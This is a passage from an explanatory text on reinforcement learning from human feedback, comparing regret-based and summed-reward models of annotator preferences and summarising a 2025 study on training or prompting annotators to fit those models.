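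So annotators seem to judge clips by regret, at least in one simple game whose rewards they had been told. The regret model's advantage in predicting their judgments is modest. The game also involved no chance, so it could not distinguish regret from a similar model based on how much a clip changes the expected total reward. The two models would differ on a winning lottery ticket, because buying it was a poor decision despite the good outcome, and only the regret model penalizes the decision.

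*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose based on regret but a method assumes they choose based on summed reward. The method learns how far each action falls short of the best one and uses that shortfall as the reward. This hardly matters for most language models, because annotators compare single complete answers, where the two models of choice largely agree. It could matter for assistants that work through many steps, where an annotator may prefer a sensible attempt that failed to a reckless one that succeeded.

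### Training people to fit the model

If the human model does not match the annotators, developers can try to change how the annotators answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this in similar games. They showed participants each clip's summed reward or regret, taught them to work it out themselves, or only reworded the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table compares each group with participants who received no such guidance:

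| Intervention | Target model | Choices moved towards it | Inferred reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching | Summed reward | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Teaching | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then a new game | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
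| Rewording the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the numbers had clear effects, but a developer who had those numbers would already know the reward. The other groups had only nine or ten people each, and the team judged the last column from graphs without a statistical test. In the third row, people followed the assumed model more closely, but the inferred reward got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed reward leaves out. Getting people to follow a model is therefore useful only if choices that fit the model reveal enough about what people want.

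Training people in the regret model did not carry over to a new game, probably because the calculations tired participants. There was also less room for improvement. In that game, untrained people already fitted the regret model better than trained people fitted the summed-reward model, which supports the earlier finding of Knox and colleagues.

Rewording the question is the easiest intervention, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people consider where each path left the van, but it significantly moved them towards regret instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking both kinds of question and fitting a different human model to each set of answers. For example, one set could show that people would rather win a lottery than lose it, and the other that they think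 buying the ticket is a mistake.
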